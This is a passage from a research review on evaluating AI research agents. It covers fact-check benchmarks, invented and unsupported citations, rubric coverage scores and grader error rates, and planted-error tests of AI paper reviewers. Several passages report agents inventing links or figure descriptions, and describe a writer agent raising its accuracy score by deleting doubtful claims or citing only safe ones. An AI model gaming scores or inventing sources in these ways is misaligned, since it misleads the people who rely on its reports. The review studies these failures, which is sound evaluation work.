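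Over three rounds with increasingly strong agents, the share of hidden tests with correct labels rose from 60.8% to 80.4%, then 85.3%, then 90.9%. The first-round gain came from combining the experts' judgment with the agent's, since the agent alone was right on only about 73%. In that round, the agent correctly disagreed with the experts on 40 sentences, and they accepted its correction on 32. It wrongly disagreed with them on another 23 and misled them on 4. A further 16 sentences stayed wrong because both the experts and the agent had misjudged them.

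The agent in the later rounds was DeepFact-Eval, which Huang and colleagues built for this purpose. It reads the whole report for context, plans several searches and summarises the documents it finds. It then goes back to each document with detailed questions about whatever the summary omitted, and searches again if it still lacks enough evidence. It matched the final labels on 83.4% of the 621 sentences in the test set with GPT-4.1, and on 87.2% with GPT-5.

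The older checkers did much worse, with accuracies between 52.5% and 58.5%. About 60% of the test sentences were supported, so approving every sentence would have been at least as accurate. SAFE approved only 41% of the supported sentences, partly because such methods judge short search snippets and tend to reject a claim when the search fails. GPT-Researcher, a general research agent that Huang and colleagues adapted for checking, approved 99% of the supported sentences, but a third of all the sentences it approved were unsupported.

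The agent's 87.2% can't be compared with the experts' 90.9%, because the experts' figure covers only the 143 hidden tests and was measured after they had seen the agents' evidence. The agent's figure may also be somewhat too high, since the experts had revised the labels partly on the advice of this same agent. The published figures imply that the GPT-5 version caught roughly 80% of the unsupported sentences and wrongly rejected 8% of the supported ones. At that false-alarm rate, a flawless report would score only about 92%, so small differences between very accurate systems would be hard to interpret.

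Such thorough checking is expensive. The GPT-4.1 version cost about $1.16 per sentence at December 2025 prices, or roughly $100 for a report with 87 statements. Checking ten related sentences together cut the cost to $0.21 per sentence but lowered accuracy to 76.3%. The benchmark took more than 400 hours of expert work, about two-thirds of it on the initial labelling.

### Three ways a citation can fail

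Checking a claim against its own citation takes less work than searching the web, but citations fail in several ways that need different tests. Suppose the bicycle report says there were 310,000 trips in 2024. It may link to a page that never existed, or to the operator's real annual review, which gives 310,000 as the figure for 2023. It may also give no source at all.

In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested about 23,000 links from ten models and research agents to see whether the sources existed. If a link was dead, they looked for it in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, and classified it as stale if the archive had a copy and as invented if it didn't. Depending on the system, 5% to 18% of links were dead and 3% to 13% were invented. Rao and colleagues regard these rates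 as lower bounds, partly because they excluded pages that blocked their program. But the invented rates could also be too high, because a real page that the archive never captured would count as invented if its link was dead.

The two research agents invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for eight models that answered with a simpler web search. This average is a poor guide to research agents in general, because nearly three-quarters of their links came from Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research, which invented 13.3%. OpenAI's research agent invented 3.5%, a lower rate than six of the eight search models. Most of its dead links were stale, which suggests it had retrieved real pages. Four other OpenAI models had no stale links, so all their dead links were apparently made up.

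Rao and colleagues tested a remedy, a small program called urlhealth that requests a page and consults the archive if the page is missing. They let three models use it to check and replace their own links while answering 435 questions. The share of dead links in the final answers fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The program couldn't classify another 10% to 20% of links, often because sites block automated visitors. When the researchers tried a sample of these in a real browser, most opened or at least existed. The much smaller GPT-5-nano did worse. It detected dead links but kept proposing ones that had already failed, and 7.5% of its final links were still dead.

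Comparing the academic citations that different models give can also expose invented ones. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), an audit of 69,557 citations from ten models, found that 95.6% of the citations on which at least three models agreed were accurate. Different models apparently rarely invent the same reference, although they often make the same mistakes when judging a claim.

*DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether cited pages support the claims attached to them, which a working link doesn't guarantee. A language model extracts each cited statement with its link, removes duplicates, then reads the page and decides whether it supports the statement. Citation accuracy, the share of these pairs that pass, was 90% for Perplexity's research agent, 84% for Grok's, 81% for Gemini's and 78% for OpenAI's. Perplexity led these four on citations but came last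 of nine in the fact-check by Wang and colleagues. The tasks and dates differ, but part of the explanation may be that the citation test skips uncited claims and doesn't check whether the cited page is correct.

This measure is still used, for example in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026), but it has known weaknesses. *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026) points out that judging one citation at a time underrates claims that combine several sources. Results also depend on the task. In *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025), most systems' citation accuracy fell when the instructions were more demanding.

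*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 newer models and measured whether their links worked separately from whether the linked pages supported their claims. For the 11 leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a relevant page, but only 39% to 77% of citations supported the specific facts. The test was strict, since a citation at the end of a passage had to support every uncited sentence before it, and a missing or uncertain fact counted as a failure.

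Onweller and colleagues found that citations supported their claims less often when models could make more tool calls, such as searches. As the limit rose from 2 to 150 calls, the share of citations that supported their claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, although nearly all links still worked and led to relevant pages. This is probably because a writer with many sources confuses which source a claim came from. If so, a pipeline with many parallel searchers could have the same problem, but this experiment didn't compare ways of organising agents.

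Because these tests skip claims with no source, a system can improve its citation accuracy by citing only its safest claims. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) also checks uncited sentences, using a language model to decide whether each one needs a source. The model exempts transitions and summaries of cited claims, but an uncited sentence that gives a number, comparison or research result gets a citation recall of zero. This could be unfair to reports that cite a source only at the first mention of a fact, so the checker in *Thomson* also accepts a claim that follows from claims it has already verified.

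Neither fact-checks nor citation tests can show which stage of a pipeline caused a failure. If the bicycle report gives the 2023 figure for 2024, a search agent may have returned the wrong page, the writer may have misread the right one, or a citation agent may have attached the wrong link. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) is about locating such mistakes.

### Newer models

The systems in these comparisons date from 2025 and early 2026, and later models make fewer factual errors. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) reports that the model scored 4.2% on an internal hallucination benchmark, compared with 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol (lower is better). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra also made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol when tested on conversations in which users had reported factual errors by earlier models. OpenAI chose these conversations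 because they are prone to errors, so these error rates don't apply to ordinary use. Two Stanford researchers told Fortune (2026) that the system card doesn't always properly explain how OpenAI ran its evaluations.

The best models now invent almost no sources, at least in one demanding test. *NitiBench+* (2026) had 33 models answer questions about Thai law from memory and checked whether each cited section existed. Claude Fable 5.1 invented none of its 6,157 citations. Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Argon each invented one, out of 4,940 and 3,692 respectively. Weaker models still invented thousands of citations.

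Giving a model a list of real sources to choose from also works well. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026), no model took more than 1.2% of its citations from outside its list, and three of the nine models took none. A pipeline can do the same by letting its writer cite only pages that the search agents opened. That would prevent invented links, but the writer could still cite a real page for a claim that the page doesn't support.

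## Measuring what a report leaves out

Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) point out in *DRBench Pro* that claim checks can't penalise missing knowledge. A writer agent can therefore raise its score by deleting doubtful claims. Deletion is also the easiest way to satisfy a reviewer agent that has objected to a claim, and reviewers often don't notice that text is missing. A coverage score measures the weighted share of a rubric's points that a report includes, so it falls if the deleted text contained one of those points.

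### Turning a rubric into a score

Experts can write a rubric for a particular request, or developers can extract one from a report that an expert has already written on the same question. A grader, usually a language model, then marks each point as present or absent. If point $i$ has weight $w_i$, and $m_i$ is 1 when the point is present and 0 when it is absent, then

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,m_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}.$$

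The denominator includes only positive weights because some rubrics also list pitfalls, which have negative weights and lower the score of a report that contains them.

Suppose a council asks whether to renew its bicycle-hire scheme, and a pipeline returns a short report in which every claim is true.

| Point in the rubric | Weight | In the report? |
|---|---|---|
| What the scheme costs the town each year | 5 | No |
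| How renewal compares with at least one alternative | 4 | No |
| When the current contract ends | 4 | Yes |
| Who uses the scheme | 3 | No |
| How many trips people made last year | 3 | Yes |
| When the scheme opened | 1 | Yes |

The report includes half of the points but only 8 of the 20 units of weight, so its coverage is 40%. A claim check would give it 100%. If the report also recommended renewal without giving a reason, and the rubric deducted 4 units for that, its score would fall to 20%.

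A bad rubric can distort the score just as much. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) found in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* that rubrics written by language models often contain requirements the task never stated. Adding an invented point with weight 5, such as the make of the bicycles, would lower the council report's coverage from 40% to 32%. Overlapping points also penalise the same failure twice. Rosset and colleagues were grading agents that use websites, and they attribute about half of their gains in agreement with people to better rubrics.

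### What research agents omit

For *ResearchRubrics*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had people write every point. Their benchmark has 101 requests and 2,593 points, about 26 per request, and took more than 2,800 hours of work. One person drafted each request with its rubric, a second suggested changes until the two agreed, and a third then reviewed the result independently. These people had strong scientific or technical backgrounds and chose topics they knew, but they weren't necessarily specialists. The weights run from −5 to 5, with 4 and 5 reserved for points an adequate answer must contain.

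Google's research agent scored 67.7%, OpenAI's 66.4% and Perplexity's 56.6% when partly satisfied points earned half marks. Without half marks, the best score was 61.5%. The agents did best on what the user had explicitly requested. Implicit requirements, such as mentioning a treatment's side effects when the user asked only how it works, and synthesis, which means connecting findings instead of listing them, together made up 45% to 50% of the failures. Implicit requirements are also among the most common points in the rubrics, so they would account for many failures even if they were no harder than the rest.

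*DeepResearch Bench II* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) instead took its points from 132 published articles and reports by experts. A language model turned each one into a research request and a list of points, and had to try again if the source itself satisfied fewer than 90% of the points on information or analysis. Annotators then corrected the lists, and specialists spent over 400 hours refining them. This produced 9,430 yes-or-no points, about 71 per request.

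Each point contains the expected answer. For example, one point requires a report to attribute the loss of workers in small cities to a mismatch in the jobs available, not just to give reasons for the loss. A wrong explanation therefore gets no credit, and the grader can reject it without knowing the subject.

The next table compares results for three of the eight systems that Li and colleagues tested in late 2025 with newer results from *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (Meituan LongCat Team, 2026). LongCat-DeepResearch is a multi-agent pipeline with planners, parallel section writers and editors.

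| System | Information | Analysis | Presentation | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 (2025) | 40% | 50% | 89% | 45% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (2025) | 39% | 49% | 92% | 45% |
| Tongyi (2025) | 23% | 36% | 86% | 30% |
| ChatGPT with GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) | 42% | 52% | 87% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 5 (2026) | 44% | 51% | 81% | 48% |
| LongCat-DeepResearch (2026) | 46% | 61% | 83% | 51% |

The two years used different graders, so small differences between them mean little. The largest gap was the same in both years. Even the best systems included less than half of the information in the experts' articles, although their reports were well presented. Mercor's *DeepResearch Bench II* page has an undated leaderboard, based on 130 of the requests, with a top score of 56.1%. On the ResearchRubrics requests, LongCat-DeepResearch scored 79.8% and ChatGPT 74.2%. ChatGPT scored 84% on explicit requirements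 and 70% on implicit ones, which suggests that implicit requirements are harder.

In LongCat's pipeline, coverage depended more on planning than on editing. When the LongCat team replaced its group of planning agents with one planner and a reviser, scores on subsets of the two benchmarks fell by 4 to 5 points. Removing the editor changed scores by about 1 point or less, which makes sense because the editor works only with facts already in the draft.

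A critic in the same pipeline reviews the plan before any section is written. In one recorded run, it flagged a relevant theory missing from the plan for a report on portfolio management. The reviser added the theory, and the final report discussed it. These reviews raised the plans' average coverage from 60% to 63%, but the finished reports scored 84.3% with them and 85.1% without. That 0.8-point difference is too small to interpret, especially since the team found that the grader could give different verdicts on identical text.

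### How often graders misjudge a rubric

A coverage score also depends on whether the grader can tell that a point is present. Dücker, Kumar and colleagues tested this in *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026), using 24 investment-banking tasks whose outputs included spreadsheets, slides and documents. Two bankers independently judged each of 2,464 points and agreed on 92.1%. After a senior reviewer settled the disagreements, 66.3% of the points were labeled as met.

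The researchers compared four graders. Gandalf, which they built, is an agent that decides which files to open and what to calculate. Archipelago reads text extracted from the files. Agent-as-a-Judge inspects files in a fixed sequence of steps. AutoRubric reads the record of what the banking agent did but never opens its files. The table gives the share of points each grader judged wrongly.

| What the grader had to check | Gandalf | Archipelago | Agent-as-a-Judge | AutoRubric |
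|---|---|---|---|---|
| A figure matches the brief or source data | 4.8% | 5.3% | 11.8% | 5.9% |
| Required sections, files or columns exist | 4.9% | 7.0% | 13.6% | 7.0% |
| A calculated figure is right | 7.0% | 9.0% | 19.3% | 11.8% |
| Dates and periods are in order | 7.0% | 14.1% | 12.2% | 11.1% |
| Titles and labels are right | 9.0% | 10.3% | 16.0% | 9.7% |
| Disclosures and narrative claims are sound | 10.3% | 8.0% | 14.5% | 9.3% |
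| Accounting conventions hold | 10.9% | 13.0% | 23.9% | 16.2% |
| A value agrees across sheets or files | 15.4% | 14.5% | 28.8% | 14.1% |
| Layout and visual style are right | 16.1% | 16.2% | 25.0% | 17.0% |
| All points | 9.2% | 10.3% | 18.5% | 11.1% |

All four graders were most reliable when looking for a particular figure. Checking whether files were consistent with each other was much harder, and opening the files didn't solve the problem. Opening files helped far more on a second set of tasks, where a grader might have to determine whether an agent had really sent a message. Archipelago misjudged 21.8% of those points and Gandalf 5.3%.

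Dücker and colleagues mainly compare graders by F1, a number between 0 and 1 that is high only if the grader detects most of the unmet points and is usually right when it calls a point unmet. On the banking tasks, Gandalf's F1 ranged from 0.72 to 0.90 depending on the underlying model. F1 was slightly higher when Gandalf graded 16 points at a time than when it graded 64 (0.88 compared with 0.86), and batches smaller than 16 increased cost without improving F1. Written guidance on banking conventions and extra data tools made no clear difference to F1. With the guidance, Gandalf found more unmet points but also rejected more points that the bankers had accepted.

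Two graders with similar F1 can give quite different coverage scores. With Gemini 3 Flash as its model, Gandalf had an F1 of 0.864 and wrongly accepted about as many points as it wrongly rejected. With GPT-6.1-Sol, its F1 was 0.849, but most of its mistakes were rejections of points that the bankers had accepted. The published error counts imply that the first version would mark about 66% of the points as met, the same share as the bankers, and the second only 56%. Anyone comparing coverage scores from different graders should therefore check how often each grader wrongly accepts points and how often it wrongly rejects them.

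When a model judges research reports, its agreement with people depends partly on how the points are written. Li and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with human annotators on 92% of points across ten reports, with an F1 of 0.90. On ResearchRubrics, where the points are often less specific, the same model's F1 was between 0.72 and 0.76, averaged over met and unmet points. Sharma and colleagues found that adding short examples to the points raised agreement by 1 to 4 percentage points, while having a language model expand the wording lowered it by 15 to 22.

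### One view of what matters

An expert's report reflects that expert's choice of what to discuss, so another good report could score badly on a rubric drawn from it. *RubricAtlas* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this problem using 3,079 Chinese financial reports. The researchers sorted the reports into 99 types, such as studies of oil and gas producers, and collected the questions that recurred within each type. A report typically addressed only about half of the questions for its type. When the researchers scored ten research agents only on questions that one source report had addressed, scores rose by 10.5 points. The published rank correlation implies that about 9 of the 45 pairs of agents changed order.

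One remedy is to combine many reports, as Wang and colleagues did. Another is to involve several people in writing each rubric. The search company Perplexity did this for *DRACO* (2026), a benchmark whose 26 subject experts included doctors and lawyers. A second expert reviewed each rubric, and two more people checked it at the end. Involving several people doesn't remove every bias, however. Perplexity chose the tasks from its users' requests, and its own system came first with 70.5%.

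The choice of model matters too if a model writes the rubric. Claude Opus 4.8 derived the 44,102 rubric points in *DRBench Pro* from links between Wikipedia articles. Claude Opus 5 had the best coverage, at 57%. Huang and colleagues rebuilt the benchmark with another company's model, Kimi K2.6, and compared four systems on ten cases. Claude still came first, but its lead over Grok 4.5 shrank from 5.6 points to 2.6.

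The bankers' 92.1% agreement shows that two people can usually tell whether a report meets a given point, but not that they would have chosen the same points. A better test is whether coverage scores match experts' overall opinions of the reports. For *DRBench Pro*, three experts independently rated 72 reports, and their average ratings had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the coverage scores.

Developers can also train systems to satisfy rubrics. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) describes using rubric scores as the reward when training report-writing agents. This is useful if the rubrics reflect what readers need, but it also encourages agents to mention every point a grader might look for. Benchmarks therefore hide the rubric from the system during the test, but developers can still train on public rubrics, such as those of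 ResearchRubrics and DeepResearch Bench II.

Padding a report may not raise its score. In *RubricAtlas*, it produced no detectable gain, while deleting relevant passages lowered the scores for the affected questions. However, Sharma and colleagues found that longer reports tended to score higher, with correlations of about 0.24 to 0.28 for two of the three agents. They think this is mostly because longer reports contain more of the required information, but couldn't rule out a grader bias towards length.

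### Reporting accuracy and coverage side by side

Suppose one report makes only true claims but covers 40% of the rubric, while another has 80% true claims and 60% coverage. Averaging the two scores gives each report 70%. A reader who will copy figures into a contract would prefer the first, and one who needs to know all the options might prefer the second. A harmonic mean, which penalises a gap between the two scores, would give 57% and 69%, putting the second report well ahead. The ranking would then depend on a choice of formula unrelated to the reports.

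A rubric can miss false statements even when it includes points for accuracy. About half of the points in *DRACO* concern factual accuracy, but almost all of them are for stating specific facts correctly, so a false statement about something else may not lower the score. Han and colleagues therefore combine an expert-designed rubric with a check of claims throughout the report, and *RubricAtlas* scores completeness separately from the soundness of the arguments.

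A useful evaluation would report the share of claims that are true, the number of claims, the weighted coverage, and any essential points that are missing. Sharma and colleagues point out that a score of 60% could mean either a dangerous gap or an adequate report that lacks polish. To judge a reviewer, evaluators need these results for both the draft and the final text. If accuracy rises and coverage falls, the writer may have deleted the disputed claims instead of correcting them.

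## Planted-error tests of reviewers

Experimenters plant errors in a sound text so that they can count how many a reviewer misses. Comparing a real draft with its revision can show whether review improved the text, but it can't provide this count, because nobody has a complete list of the draft's errors. Most planted-error experiments use scientific papers by human authors, and the reviewers are models or multi-agent systems that write referee reports.

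### How to plant an error

Suppose an accurate report on a bicycle-hire scheme gives 310,000 trips in both its summary and a table. If an experimenter changes the figure to 370,000 only in the summary, a reviewer can find the error without outside information by comparing the two. If the experimenter changed the table as well, the report would be consistent, and only someone with the operator's figures could find the error. The experimenter could not then judge from a miss how carefully the reviewer had read.

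Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors in 55 computer-science papers and left the contradicting evidence in place. One error changed the speed-up claimed in an abstract from 2.25-fold to 2.5-fold, while the results section still gave 2.25.

The texts should also be newer than the reviewer's training data, since a model that has read the original could recognise a changed number from memory. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) used 15 astrophysics papers from one day in April 2026 and 15 machine-learning papers from one day in July, all newer than the training data of every model it used. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) also required papers to have passed peer review. If a paper already contains a serious mistake, a model may report that mistake instead of the planted one and get no credit for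 it.

Some planted errors turn out not to be errors. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* used a program to locate equations and passages that could be falsified, one model to write the false versions, and another to discard edits that looked like typos or did no harm, such as a changed parameter that still satisfied its limits. The researchers then inspected 40 of the surviving edits by hand and judged 33 to be genuine errors, 2 to be no error and 5 to be ambiguous. A reviewer loses marks for rightly ignoring a harmless edit, so even a perfect reviewer might score well below 100% on these edits.

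The next step is to match the reviewer's comments to the answer key, which language models usually do. A comment that "the figures need checking" would fit almost any numerical error, so Alharbi counted an error as found only if the review identified both where it was and what was wrong. Zubeldia and colleagues used three models from different companies to do the matching. All three agreed on 93.5% of 4,084 verdicts, but a person checked the matching for only one paper.

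Finally, the reviewer should read a copy of each text without planted errors, so that the test also counts false alarms. Each complaint about that copy needs checking, because published papers contain errors of their own and the complaint may be correct.

### Detection in full papers

In a late-2025 study, Xi and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 plant 713 errors in recent machine-learning papers, each meant to invalidate one of the paper's main claims. Five models then ranked the passages they thought most likely to contain an error. GPT-5 did best, with the planted error in its top three passages 19.2% of the time and in its top ten 39.1% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the error in its top ten 21.5% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro 19.8%.

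In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The models found nearly every error in the first set, so Litvak made the test harder by also deleting information, such as a sentence explaining how the authors had calculated their main measure. The table gives results for some of the systems, including the commercial reviewing services Refine.ink and Reviewer3.

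| System | Date of test | Errors found (of 100) | Comments written |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | June 2026 | 71 | 512 |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | June 2026 | 66 | 704 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | March 2026 | 60 | 356 |
| Refine.ink | June 2026 | 57 | 305 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, with thinking | June 2026 | 52 | 227 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | March 2026 | 42 | 203 |
| Reviewer3 | June 2026 | 30 | 125 |

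Systems that wrote more comments generally found more errors. Litvak didn't check the comments that matched no planted error, so GPT-5.5's other 441 or so comments could describe anything from real flaws in the original papers to invented ones. Litvak chose the papers for variety, licence and file format, not date, so some models may have been trained on the originals.

All the systems together found 93 of the errors. Running the same model three times added nothing, so the gain came from combining different systems, as one would expect if their misses are only partly correlated. But the eleven systems in Litvak's full ranking wrote 3,641 comments in total, including duplicates, so a writer agent would have to sort through about 360 per paper to benefit from the pooled detection rate.

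The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. Litvak had removed one paper's statement that the authors had reported every measure and exclusion, along with the details of their preregistration (the public plan researchers file before collecting data). Without these, readers can't rule out that the authors tried many analyses and reported only the ones that worked, and a careful referee would ask about this. An omission leaves no false sentence to notice, so the reviewer has to know what should be there. Litvak points to AbsenceBench, an earlier test in which models did badly at identifying deleted passages even when given the original document.

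*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* planted errors in papers from eight fields, from econometrics to genomics. The best performer, an open-source system called OpenAIReview running on GPT-5.5, found 71.6% of the planted errors in 24 papers, compared with 59.8% for GPT-5.5 reading each paper in one go. OpenAIReview reads a paper one passage at a time and keeps a running summary of definitions, equations and claims, so it can notice when a passage contradicts something many pages earlier. This procedure helped weaker models more, raising DeepSeek-V4-Flash from 31.0% to 55.8%, for example.

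OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 found 85% of flaws in experimental design or analysis and 83% of false claims, but only 47% of small changes to equations, such as a reversed sign. The running summary hardly helped with the equation changes, since the single request found 46% of them. The test itself may explain part of the shortfall, because most of the doubtful edits in the manual inspection were changed numbers and empirical claims.

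Pooling the findings of six models raised detection to 83.3%. Two other systems did worse than most of the models did with a single request, probably because they report only the five to ten problems they rank as most important. One of them, Reviewer3, found 26.5%, close to its result in Litvak's test. A short list of priorities may suit a busy author, but it leaves out most of the errors in a bad draft.

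### Type and severity

Zubeldia and colleagues planted 357 errors of four types: misrepresented citations, wrong numbers, wrong mathematics, and general problems such as an abstract that contradicts the paper. Each error was subtle, clear or blatant. A subtle numerical error might be a figure whose second decimal differs between the abstract and the text, and a blatant one might be percentages that add up to more than 100. The researchers spread each paper's twelve errors over three copies so that no copy contained an unnatural number of them.

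They tested twelve systems, including their own multi-agent reviewer, Skepthical. Its separate modules retrieve the cited papers and compare them with the claims, check equations with computer algebra, recompute numbers in code, and collect general criticisms from several companies' models. Another system, Claude Code, is a general coding agent that can read files, run programs and fetch papers. It ran on Claude Opus 4.7. The table compares Skepthical and Claude Code with a single call to GPT-5.5. Claude Code and GPT-5.5 both received long instructions adapted from Skepthical's. The first figure in each cell is for astrophysics and the second is for machine learning.

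| Error type | Skepthical | GPT-5.5 | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 47% / 53% | 18% / 58% | 27% / 60% |
| Numbers | 80% / 91% | 80% / 91% | 91% / 87% |
| Mathematics | 74% / 78% | 76% / 91% | 71% / 71% |
| General | 82% / 84% | 73% / 84% | 56% / 76% |
| All | 71% / 77% | 61% / 81% | 61% / 73% |

The results for astrophysics and machine learning differ most on citation errors. Claude Code could have downloaded the cited astrophysics papers but never did, while Skepthical's citation module was required to download them. This mattered in astrophysics but made no clear difference in machine learning. Zubeldia and colleagues attribute this difference partly to the errors, since general knowledge of the field was enough to expose 14 of the 45 citation errors in machine learning but only 4 of the 45 in astrophysics. The models also seem to know the machine-learning literature better.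 A reviewer in a pipeline that writes about unfamiliar or very recent subjects would probably need to open the sources, as in astrophysics.

The multi-agent design as a whole had no consistent advantage. Skepthical clearly beat GPT-5.5 in astrophysics, but the difference in machine learning was within the margin of error. With a shorter version of the instructions, GPT-5.5 found 69% and 76% of the errors, about the same as Skepthical. Skepthical also made more calls and used models from three companies, so its lead in astrophysics may not come from dividing the work among agents.

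The best reviewers, the three systems in the table, found between 57% and 73% of even the subtle errors. Two small open models that their developers had adapted specifically for reviewing papers found less than 5% of the blatant ones.

The newest models in these tests of full papers were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Their developers have since replaced both, so current detection rates are probably higher. GPT-5.5 found between 60% and 81% of the errors across the three sets of experiments, roughly twice GPT-5's rate in the 2025 test. That comparison is only a rough measure of progress, because the errors differed and Xi and colleagues limited each model to ten passages.

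### What the request changes

A reviewer may miss an error because it is unable to find it or because it never looked for it. Xi and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which models such as GPT-4 struggled to find flaws in 13 papers when asked to review them, but did better when asked to find errors. The same is true of newer models. Zubeldia and colleagues tested each of their models with both a one-sentence request for a referee's report and 978 lines of instructions adapted from Skepthical.

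| Reviewer | Astrophysics: short request | Astrophysics: long | Machine learning: short request | Machine learning: long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 61% | 61% | 64% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 37% | 53% | 44% | 72% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12% | 37% | 11% | 51% |
| Claude Code (Opus 4.7) | 29% | 61% | 34% | 73% |

Claude Code had the same model and tools in both conditions, so the instructions alone account for its improvement. The logs of the astrophysics runs suggest that it improved because the long request led it to write and run 21 programs to check the papers' figures. With the short request, it only read the paper and replied, so giving a reviewer tools doesn't guarantee that it will use them.

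Alharbi found the same effect, at much lower detection rates, with two older open models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large. When asked simply for a review, they reported 12.1% of the planted errors. Adding an instruction to check the abstract's numbers against the results, and figure descriptions against the figures, raised this to 22.2%. Without that instruction, neither model detected a reversed trend, such as a statement that accuracy falls with depth when the tables show it rising. Supplying the figures along with the text made detection worse, and half of the reviews written from the text alone described figures that the model had not received.

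General reviews can also miss broken reasoning. Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, altered 133 papers so that the results no longer supported the conclusions, or the conclusions no longer supported the main finding. They also made harmless edits, such as switching between American and British spelling, because a model may write a different review after any change to its input. They then measured whether the reviews became more negative or said more about the research's soundness. For models such as GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, breaking the logic had no more effect than the harmless edits. The method can detect a difference, since it found a clear one for an artificial reviewer that always mentioned the flaw.

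In *ProReviewer*, Fang, Feng and Gurevych (2026) used 115 of these altered papers to test whether a general review would mention the error among the paper's weaknesses. Their system, also called ProReviewer, keeps a log of claims to verify and questions to resolve, and uses it to choose which section to read next. Its reviews mentioned 27% of the errors. The best competing system, which ran on a far larger model, mentioned 21%, and two models that the researchers had trained to imitate human reviews mentioned 2% and 5%.

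In some of ProReviewer's failures, the error appeared in the log but not in the final review. A pipeline could have the same problem, because the writer normally sees only the review. A reviewer that must write a balanced assessment has to choose what to mention, so asking it for a complete list of errors may be better when the writer's job is to correct them.

### Human reviewers

Human referees also miss most planted errors. In the controlled trials that *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* summarises, they reported between a quarter and a third of the errors or weaknesses that experimenters had inserted into a manuscript, and training them helped little. The best models of mid-2026 found a larger share in their own tests, but those tests used different papers and errors, so the percentages aren't directly comparable.

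Journal referees probably miss errors partly because they must also judge novelty, importance and clarity. Xi and colleagues cite evidence that people assess each criterion less well when they must consider several at once. A narrower task would not eliminate the problem, since the doctoral students in the *DeepFact* study checked single sentences and still missed more than a quarter of the planted errors.

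### Calculations with a known answer

The newest models do far better on short calculations. *MedPhysBench* (Nusrat, 2026) tested how well twelve models check calculations in medical physics, such as how long a radiotherapy machine should run to deliver a prescribed dose. The models received all the inputs and a colleague's calculation, which was correct half of the time and otherwise contained one planted error. In one version they saw the full worksheet, and in the other only the final result. The table gives results for eight of the models, tested in October 2026.

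| Model | Worksheet: errors found | Worksheet: false alarms | Result only: errors found | Result only: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 1% | 97% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 99% | 0% | 97% | 0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 1% | 100% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99% | 1% | 99% | 4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 100% | 0% | 97% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 99% | 2% | 99% | 11% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 82% | 5% | 96% | 39% |
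| Mistral Large 3 | 96% | 67% | 90% | 85% |

The first five models found at least 96.7% of the errors in both versions, with at most 4% false alarms. Mistral Large 3 also found at least 90% in both versions, but mainly because it rejected most of the calculations, including the correct ones.

Several things make this easier than reviewing a paper. The model checks a single calculation and is given every input. A published protocol determines the right answer, so the model can work out the result and compare. In a paper or a research report, it must first decide which of several hundred statements to check, and the evidence may be many pages away or in another document. Most of the planted errors were also large, with 85% changing the result by at least 5%. Nusrat found that a crude test that only flagged results outside the normal range, without doing any calculation, would catch 37% of the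 errors with 5% false alarms.

Another experiment used 20 worksheets, attributed to a colleague, that all left out a correction for the distance between the radiation source and the patient. The omission made the results 3% to 6.5% too high, although every number on the page followed from the formulas shown. GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 noticed the missing step in all 20. Three weaker models accepted between 16 and 18 of the worksheets. One of them, GPT-6 Luna, had applied the correction in 17 of its own 20 calculations, so a model that can do a task correctly may still miss the error in someone else's work.

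Claude Opus 5.5 was less reliable when it saw only the result. It accepted 6 of the 20 wrong results and rejected 6 of 20 correct ones, even though it made no mistakes when it did the calculations itself. Still, strong models can evidently detect an omission when they know from an established procedure which steps to expect. A psychology paper or a report for a council has no fixed sequence of steps, but a list of required points might serve a similar purpose.

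### When the reviewer is wrong

Half of the calculations in Nusrat's test were wrong, but errors are usually much rarer in practice. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 calculations are wrong, and a reviewer has the same detection and false-alarm rates as Claude Opus 5.5 had when it saw only results. The reviewer would find 99 of the errors and raise 396 false alarms, so only 20% of its reports would be correct. In the earlier break-even example, the writer needed 29% for review to do more good than harm.

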